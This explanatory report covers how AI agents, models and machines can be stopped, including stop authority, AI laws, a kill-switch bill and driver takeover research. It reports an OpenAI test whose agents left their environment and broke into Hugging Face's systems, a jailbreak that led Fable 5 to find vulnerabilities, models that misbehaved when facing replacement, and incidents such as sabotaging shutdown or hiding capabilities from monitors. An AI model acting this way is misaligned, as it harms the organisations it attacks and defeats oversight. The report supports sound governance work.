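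If the company decides it can't trust the agent, it deactivates the agent. It closes the agent's accounts at the bank, in the accounting system and in the mailbox, and deletes its scheduled tasks and stored notes. It also removes the agent from any approval chain, because invoices may otherwise wait forever for a sign-off. The company must correct the supplier records too, since deactivating the agent doesn't undo its changes. The model itself keeps running for the provider's other customers.

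### Which payments the company can recall

Whether the company can get a payment back depends on how far the payment has been processed. Banking rules vary by country and payment system, so the table shows only what usually applies.

| Where the payment is | Can the company recall it? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's queue or an unsent batch | Yes, by cancelling it | 4 payments, 16,000 |
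| At the bank, dated for Friday | Usually, until the bank starts processing it | 2 payments, 8,000 |
| Completed as an ordinary transfer | Sometimes, if the bank asks for its return in time | 3 payments, 12,000 |
| Completed as an instant transfer | Seldom, unless the recipient agrees | 1 payment, 4,000 |

Prompt cancellation therefore saves 24,000 of the 40,000. Whether the company recovers the other 16,000 depends largely on who has it. Northgate Tiling does business with the company and will probably return the money or deduct it from future bills, but a fraudster would already have moved it.

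A bank can usually stop an uncashed cheque, and a card issuer can sometimes reverse a payment after a dispute. A confirmed cryptocurrency transfer is normally final unless the recipient sends the money back.

The company can make more payments recallable by delaying them. If the agent had to wait a day before paying an account for the first time, the clerk could cancel any first payment ordered in the previous 24 hours. The delay would inconvenience new suppliers, but a lost payment would be much worse. The same approach suits other actions that are hard to undo. An agent can move deleted files to a recycle bin or hold outgoing e-mails for ten minutes.

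### Stopping someone else's agent

Unlike the invoice company, Hugging Face did not know whose agent it had to stop when an AI agent system broke into its computers in July 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff stopped it. The company still did not know which model was behind the agents when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

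On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been responsible for the intrusion, during an internal test. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the agents four days after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems without knowing who ran them, but it could not halt the model, the program or their servers because it controlled none of them. A victim in this position has to ask the operator to stop the agents, and cannot do so until it knows who the operator is. Companies that run powerful agents should therefore monitor their outgoing traffic themselves and publish an emergency contact that someone answers at any hour.

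### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The provider of a hosted model can stop it for every customer at once. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

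Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

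Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Anthropic left its other models running.

The government had first demanded the withdrawal by telephone at 1 p.m. Eastern time, giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., more than seven hours after the telephone deadline and more than four and a half hours after the written order.

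Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the evidence justified a stop. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only simple vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's tests are a good reason to doubt that this jailbreak added much danger, but they do not show that the next one would add as little.

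The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had previously considered remote use of cloud software not to be an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By the end of June, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

Access came back in stages:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
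| 9 June | Available to selected partners | Available to the public |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone |
| 26 June | Licence requirement lifted for named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees | Still withdrawn |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Access restored | Access restored worldwide |

The letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). This condition was much easier to apply than the original one, because a provider can usually tell which organisation an account belongs to but seldom the user's nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

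Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is supersession for a single request. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

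Anthropic called the withdrawal a suspension. Under this report's definitions, the version of Fable 5 released on 9 June was deactivated, like the original 737 MAX, because the model returned only with new safeguards and the government's consent.

For a customer whose agent relied on Fable 5, the withdrawal was a stop at the fourth point in Perez's list. The program was still running, but its model no longer responded. Some programs switch to another model automatically. That works for summarising documents, but the invoice agent should pause first, because a new model might not detect that a half-finished payment has already gone to the bank. A person can check the pending payments and then restart the work with a substitute model that the company has already tested.

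### Withdrawn, retired or deleted

When a provider announces that a model is no longer available, it may have done any of three things, which differ in how easily the provider could run the model again.

| What the provider has done | What remains | What it takes to run the model again |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn it from users | The model, ready to run | Restoring access |
| Retired it and kept the weights | The stored weights | Servers, compatible software and a decision to use them |
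| Deleted every copy of the weights | Perhaps the training data and code | Training a new model, which would not be identical |

Developers have published little about when they would withdraw a model already in use. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying development or release, but Perez found that none provides for halting a running model. After the June order, Anthropic proposed a shared scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help, and how easy they are to use and to find. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is of the most severe kind, but these need not include withdrawing the model.

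Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and the cost and complexity of keeping old models available grow roughly in line with their number. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). The promise went further than any Mowshowitz had seen from other AI developers (*Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*). Anthropic also hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point (*Model deprecations*).

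One reason for the policy is that keeping a model's weights might make retirement less of a threat to it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* reports that in tests some Claude models were motivated to misbehave when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

A retired model may still be available. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic normally keeps only a retired model's weights, but it made an exception and left Opus 3 open to paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. A customer who needs a model to be out of use should therefore check that requests to it fail.

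OpenAI reported on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted an unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, and had restricted researchers' access to it. Encryption gives some protection against theft or casual reuse, as long as few people hold the key. Because the model was encrypted rather than deleted, OpenAI could still decrypt it and run it again.

Anthropic has promised not to delete any model it has released to the public, however dangerous the model turns out to be, although a court or agency might still order it to. The promise does not cover experimental models that the company has neither released nor used much internally.

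## Who may use each control, and under what rules

*Stop authority* is the recognised right of a person or body to use a control or order its use. An organisation needs to assign it in advance, because a worker who has to check whether they are allowed to stop a machine may act too late. For each control, the organisation must decide who may act at once, who must be asked first, who may forbid the action, who may make it permanent, and who acts when one of these people is absent.

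### The escalator and the refinery

Who may use a control, and under what rules, depends largely on how dangerous it is to stop the system. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button in an emergency, because recognising the hazard takes no training and stopping is usually safe. A drawback of letting anyone stop the machine is that it may be impossible to establish later who did.

Stopping a refinery the wrong way can cause a fire, so US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees have the right to refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, as Perez explains. Refusing protects the employee but leaves the plant running. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend shutting a unit down over a process safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator who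 runs that unit order the shutdown.

This rule separates noticing a danger from deciding how to respond. A contractor who smells gas may be the first to know of a leak but may not know which valve to close first. The operator knows this, and can order the shutdown without asking a manager who may be worried about lost production. A recommendation achieves nothing if the operator ignores it, so an organisation that copies the rule should also require the operator to answer within a set time and to record the reason for any refusal.

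### Assigning authority over a hospital's robots

Suppose a hospital has 12 robots that carry medicines, blood samples and meals along its corridors. Stopping one carries little risk, but stopping all of them could delay urgent test results. The table shows one way to assign authority.

| | Take over one delivery (supersession) | Stop one robot (disengagement) | Stop all 12 robots (disengagement) | Withdraw the robots for good (deactivation) |
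|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act at once | Any nurse or porter | Anyone, including patients and visitors | The logistics supervisor on shift | Nobody; the operations director decides |
| Whom they must ask first | The pharmacist, if the robot carries controlled drugs | Nobody | Nobody, but the supervisor must warn the pharmacy and laboratory immediately | The pharmacy, the laboratory, the nursing staff and the safety officer |
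| Who may forbid it | The pharmacist, for controlled drugs | Nobody | Nobody | Accident investigators, until they have the evidence they need |
| Who acts if that person is absent | Another nurse or porter; another pharmacist for controlled drugs | Whoever is nearest | The night manager, then the senior nurse on duty | The director's named deputy |

Nobody may forbid a person from stopping a hospital delivery robot, because a mistaken stop usually just delays a meal, while waiting for permission could lead to a patient being injured. Taking over a delivery is more restricted if the robot is carrying morphine. A nurse may still stop the robot, but must wait beside it until the pharmacist agrees to open the compartment.

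A deputy needs the authority to act when the supervisor cannot be reached, not just an instruction to keep phoning. The hospital could let the night manager stop the fleet if the supervisor has not answered within two minutes. Deactivation can wait for someone authorized to do it, because the robots can stay disengaged in the meantime.

### Checking the table with four questions

Perez proposes four questions for judging any arrangement for stopping a system: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The hospital's table covers the second question fairly well, but it has gaps on all four.

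The red button stops only one robot's wheels. If the robot has a spring-loaded brake, staff may then be unable to push it aside for a resuscitation team. The hospital should buy robots with a lever that releases the brake without switching on the motor. The scheduling software may also respond to the stop by sending a second robot down the same corridor, so the button must suspend that route too.

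The supervisor is authorized to stop the whole fleet but may be unable to. If the robots take their orders from the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer controls whether they stop. Perez considers this mismatch between legal authority and technical capacity the central problem in stopping AI agents. The hospital can solve it by installing its own switch, or with a contract that requires the manufacturer to carry out a stop order at any hour.

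The table omits how much evidence is needed to use each control. For a single robot, a bystander's worry is enough. For the fleet, the hospital could require an injury, the same fault in two robots during one shift, or a warning from the manufacturer. The supervisor should not have to prove a common cause first, since that may take engineers several days.

A cleaner who has watched three different robots clip the same door frame may know more about the fault than the supervisor. Under the rules in the table, the cleaner can stop those robots one at a time but has no authority over the other nine. One remedy, suggested by the refinery rule, is to let any employee recommend a fleet stop and require the supervisor to answer.

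### When a public authority wants a stop

Government inspectors often have less power to stop a system than its operators have. Under US workplace safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court is impracticable. The EU's Seveso Directive, which covers sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, goes further. As Perez notes, it requires member states to prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

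Requiring a regulator to go to court before it acts protects a company from a hasty official, but court proceedings take time. A temporary order lets the regulator stop the danger before the case is argued. That suits fast-moving hazards better, provided the order expires unless the regulator can justify renewing it.

### Stop provisions in AI law

The table lists the main stop provisions in the AI laws of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam. In the EU's AI Act, a *provider* is usually the company that develops a system and a *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

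| Provision | Who acts | What justifies it | What they may or must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | The people overseeing a high-risk system | Their own judgement | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The same people | Not specified | Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | The same dates |
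| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk | Suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities | The same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Necessity | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Request an emergency shutdown | In force; the article dates from 2020 |
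| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or the state agency | A serious incident | Suspend or recall the system, or require this | Since 1 March 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 35 | The state AI authority | Its own finding of a risk of serious harm | Request suspension or termination of a system already in use when the law took effect | Until March 2027, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance |

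The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The deadline for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The deadline for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts, is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

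Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients, and a nurse sees that it has ranked a patient with chest pain too low. Under Article 14(4)(d), the nurse can move the patient up, which is supersession of a single output. If the system keeps making the same mistake, the nurse can halt it under Article 14(4)(e), and the hospital must suspend its use under Article 26(5). Both the halt and the suspension are disengagement. Other hospitals may keep using the system, because a deployer's duty covers only its own use.

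The AI Act requires the halt to leave the system "in a safe state" but does not define that state. It also gives no public authority the power to use the stop button. Perez points out that Article 26(5) is also weak because it leaves the deployer to decide whether there is a risk, with no independent means of finding one, and to monitor the system against instructions the provider wrote. The nurse could spot the misplaced patient without inside knowledge, but a small error spread over thousands of patients would be much harder to notice.

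Article 93(1)(c) concerns the general-purpose models on which other systems run. The Commission's demand is called a "request", but a provider that refuses it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The measures affect the model's availability on the market, and withdrawing a model from sale does not by itself stop the copies that customers are already running.

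The hospital's delivery robots are regulated differently from its patient-sorting system. The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to another part of Annex I so that machines follow their own sector's rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. A further act is due to add the technical duties for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Until then, the regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. These requirements include a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop, stop controls that take priority over start controls, and an emergency stop on most machines.

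Korea's provision has the clearest trigger, and an agency can use it without completing an investigation. Anyone who receives a request must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science minister may only recommend that developers build in an emergency shutdown, so an agency could request a shutdown function that the developer never built. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no body has been set up to exercise it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaking its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

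Of the three laws, Vietnam's allocates responsibility most completely. The developer and provider must act on a serious incident, users must report it, and the state agency can require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. Under the transitional rule, the state authority can act on a risk before any incident occurs.

### Forty instruments, seven with binding stops

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, both Korean acts, Vietnam's law, two Chinese measures on AI services and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the requirements in the EU act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean act apply to an AI system in operation. The other four require a service or its use to be suspended or restricted. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence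 within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

Perez chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, including technical standards and companies' own frameworks. The selection leaves out laws on existing activities in which people now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a kind of output, such as deepfakes. Perez does not present it as a survey of every country.

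A provision counted as a binding stop if it was binding and either gave someone the power to order an interruption or required someone to carry one out or make one possible. An order to stop breaking the law counted if obeying it might mean shutting down the service. Suspending a single user did not count. NIST's MANAGE 2.4, which is voluntary, is among the 33 instruments without a binding stop.

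The forty include 13 similar laws from 12 American states on companion chatbots, none of which requires an operator to end a conversation. Counting those 13 as one would raise the proportion from 17.5% to 25% (seven out of 28). The survey's omission of vehicle codes matters more, since some of the strongest powers over autonomous machines come from transport law. California's regulator, for example, could bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways without any AI statute. The survey is good evidence that AI laws seldom provide for stopping a system, but it doesn't show that governments lack the power to stop an autonomous machine.

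The gap is widest for AI that is not part of an already regulated product. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Neither state's law lets the office that receives the report interrupt the model. The US government used export controls to force the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

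### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability in some circumstances. The bill would also have required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

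The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give a public authority the power to order an AI system stopped. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give an authority power over a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

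The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a new model in its first year on sale. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close that gap through the bill's provision for regular updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems.

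Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. This last measure, called supersession, may be the most useful for a hospital or power company that relies on the system.

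The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
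- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check that it had, for example by an inspection, which is better than relying on the company's word. However, the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

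A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold.

As of 30 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If that fails, someone will have to reintroduce it. By then, Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be their fourth-ranking member there.

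### Arguments over a government stop power

Supporters argue that companies should not be free to decide whether their systems can be stopped. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI as saying that no law guarantees that the developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu added that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. When Anthropic contested the June order, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

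The Secretary would have to find that an incident had occurred, consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress. A court could also review the order. Critics fear that officials would abuse the power, but Charles (2026) overstates the case in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a commentary for the conservative site Townhall, by warning that the government could shut down AI "on a whim".

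The bill defines an incident broadly. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's text requires only an unintended goal and sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that changed its own safety settings without permission could count as an incident even if it damaged nothing. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find an event like this, and the company would have to comply with the order before any court reviewed the evidence. Requiring a minimum level of actual or threatened harm would reduce this risk, as would having the order lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it.

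An order given in good faith could also do harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model. The bill tells the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. But an emergency order has to be proportionate only to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which does not clearly include the damage the stop itself would cause. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to weigh that damage and to allow time for switching to a backup when the danger permits.

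The bill may also be too narrow to cover the event that prompted it. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, but the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast points out. OpenAI could argue that the whole intrusion was part of a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The Secretary could extend the rules to unreleased models by redefining a covered system, but only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

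## Testing whether people use the control in time

A person who has a working control and the authority to use it may still use it too late or not at all. Most experiments on this involve cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over.

### How long drivers take

*Takeover time* is the time between a request or failure and the moment a person has effective control of the task. Most experiments measure a shorter interval, which ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. A common threshold is turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, which a driver may do before knowing what is in the next lane.

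*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the variation among these averages, and individual drivers vary more.

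Much of the variation in takeover times comes from differences in urgency. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over, so a long takeover time does not show that the driver could not have taken over faster. The table gives the average effect of several conditions, based on comparisons within the same experiment.

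| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |

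The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. A second task slows drivers most when it occupies their hands, probably because putting down a phone and reaching for the wheel takes longer than noticing the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later paper covering 51 studies, also supports giving drivers a clear request. It associates alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times and head-up displays with 14.8% shorter times. However, it links heavier traffic to shorter times, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a published figure for the effect of traffic and has to test in the conditions its drivers will meet.

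Drivers also need time after their first input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles, in which researchers suggested giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. On average, the suggested time was 6 seconds longer than the measured takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In one experiment that tested margins of 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate. Drivers may treat a very early takeover request as a false alarm.

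Some cars give almost no warning that the driver needs to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars at the limits of their lane keeping. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waits for such a request will almost certainly be too late, so drivers of these cars are protected only if they watch the road continuously.

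### Why the average is the wrong design figure

Takeover times are skewed because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but a few people take very long. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a small experiment that combined sounds with smells, the median for the nine takeovers that followed a sound alone was 2.76 seconds, but slow responses raised the mean to 3.78 seconds.

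Zhang and colleagues found that the mean response time was typically about 1.12 times the median in studies that reported both. Response times often follow a log-normal curve. If individual drivers' times do so here, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, we can calculate the share of drivers who have not yet responded at each moment.

| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet responded |
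|---|---|
| 2.72 s (the mean) | 40% |
| 5 s | 6.6% |
| 7 s | 1.4% |
| 10 s | 0.16% |

If a car gave drivers only the mean time to take control, two in five would not have control when they needed it. Even the 7 seconds that many experiments allow would be too short for about 1 driver in 70, and those drivers would still need time to deal with the hazard.

The curve is only an illustration, and it is least reliable for the slowest drivers, who matter most. It also leaves out people who never respond. If 1 driver in 200 is asleep or unconscious, the share of drivers who have not responded after 10 seconds rises from 0.16% to about 0.66%, and waiting a little longer hardly reduces it. The car therefore needs a way to stop by itself, as the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping require when a driver does not respond to a request to take over. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages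 cannot show how much time is safe, because crashes come from the extreme cases.

### How well people drive afterwards

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers on real roads. The 364 drivers were using systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In 65.6% of takeovers made by braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the system switched off. A log that records only when the system switched off therefore often doesn't show when the driver began to act.

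In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these cases, Wang and Zhou compared the *time to collision* (how long the cars would take to collide if both kept their speeds) before and after the switch-off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

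The choice of cases partly explains this, since a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. For the same reason, a test should continue after the driver takes control, or it may leave out the most dangerous moment.

A test that measures only takeover time can miss drivers who take over quickly but then make mistakes. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, let 24 people sleep in a driving simulator and then woke them with a request to take over within 30 seconds. Drivers made more errors after waking from deeper sleep than when they had been awake, although their takeover times were not clearly longer. The clearest delay came after the lightest stage of sleep.

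### What simulators cannot show

Nearly all the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous situation safely and are good for comparing conditions, for example whether a sound works better than a light. They are much less reliable for predicting how many seconds a driver will need on the road.

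Several features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be in a real surprise. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. The averages also leave out people who never responded. But participants in a simulator are in no danger, which may make them less hurried. Because these errors act in opposite directions, no simple correction can make simulator results match those on the road.

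Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average from the experiments. But the manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road, so their times probably aren't a good guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

The second task is also artificial when researchers assign it. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* compared assigned tasks with ones that participants chose, as drivers do, but it too used a simulator and measured only immediate effects. An afternoon's session can't show how closely someone watches the road after six months without a problem.

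### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps, tightening his shirt around his throat. Video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past, according to Braddish's *Escalator accident*. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. The first emergency call came after 18 minutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call*. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later, as Perez recounts.

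The button worked, and passers-by were free to press it. Indifference is only part of the explanation, since two people tried to help but did not use the button. Perez also cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Some passers-by may not have known that the button existed or that they were allowed to press it.

The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. *Escalator Safety* (2026), a notice from the neighbouring City of Cambridge, advises people to look for the buttons at the top and bottom before they step on. At the end of July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and she injured her hand. The person ahead of her pressed the stop button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Elevator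 World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that the authority praised the rider who pressed the button and repeated that any member of the public may stop an escalator.

The campaign may have helped, but two accidents aren't enough to prove it. In July, someone was on the escalator just ahead of the victim, whereas in February people were passing on the stairs alongside. The authority could find out more by asking a few hundred riders, before and after a campaign, to point to the nearest stop button.

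### Pilots who continue, and pilots caught unprepared

Training does not remove the problem. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing, climb away and try again (a *go-around*) if the approach is *unstable*, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites.

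Pilots know the rule that they should abandon an unstable approach, have the authority to do so and can start a go-around within seconds. But most unstable approaches probably end in an ordinary landing, so each one that a pilot continues makes the rule seem less necessary. Airlines have responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Any organisation that sets a trigger for stopping a system could count how often staff act when the system reaches it. If they act 3% of the time, either the trigger is wrong or the staff need a warning, more support or an automatic stop.

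In the Air France 447 accident, the pilots took over but were unprepared to do so. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of the Airbus A330 while it was cruising over the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One pilot took the controls within seconds and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and the crew did not recover it. It hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

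The pilot's hands were on the controls almost at once, which is a fast takeover by the measure used in most driving experiments, but the crew never gained effective control. A test of such a handover has to include the failed instruments and misleading warnings that would come with it, and has to continue until the aircraft is flying steadily.

### What stopped 1,213 harmful AI systems

No comparable measurements of response time exist for AI systems in general, but Perez has studied whether anyone stopped such systems at all, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the method and examined the other 1,400. Excluding 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

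In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. An apology, a later correction or a lawsuit did not count, and neither did withdrawing a system after the harm was complete. In the remaining 241, these were the ways in which the system was stopped:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
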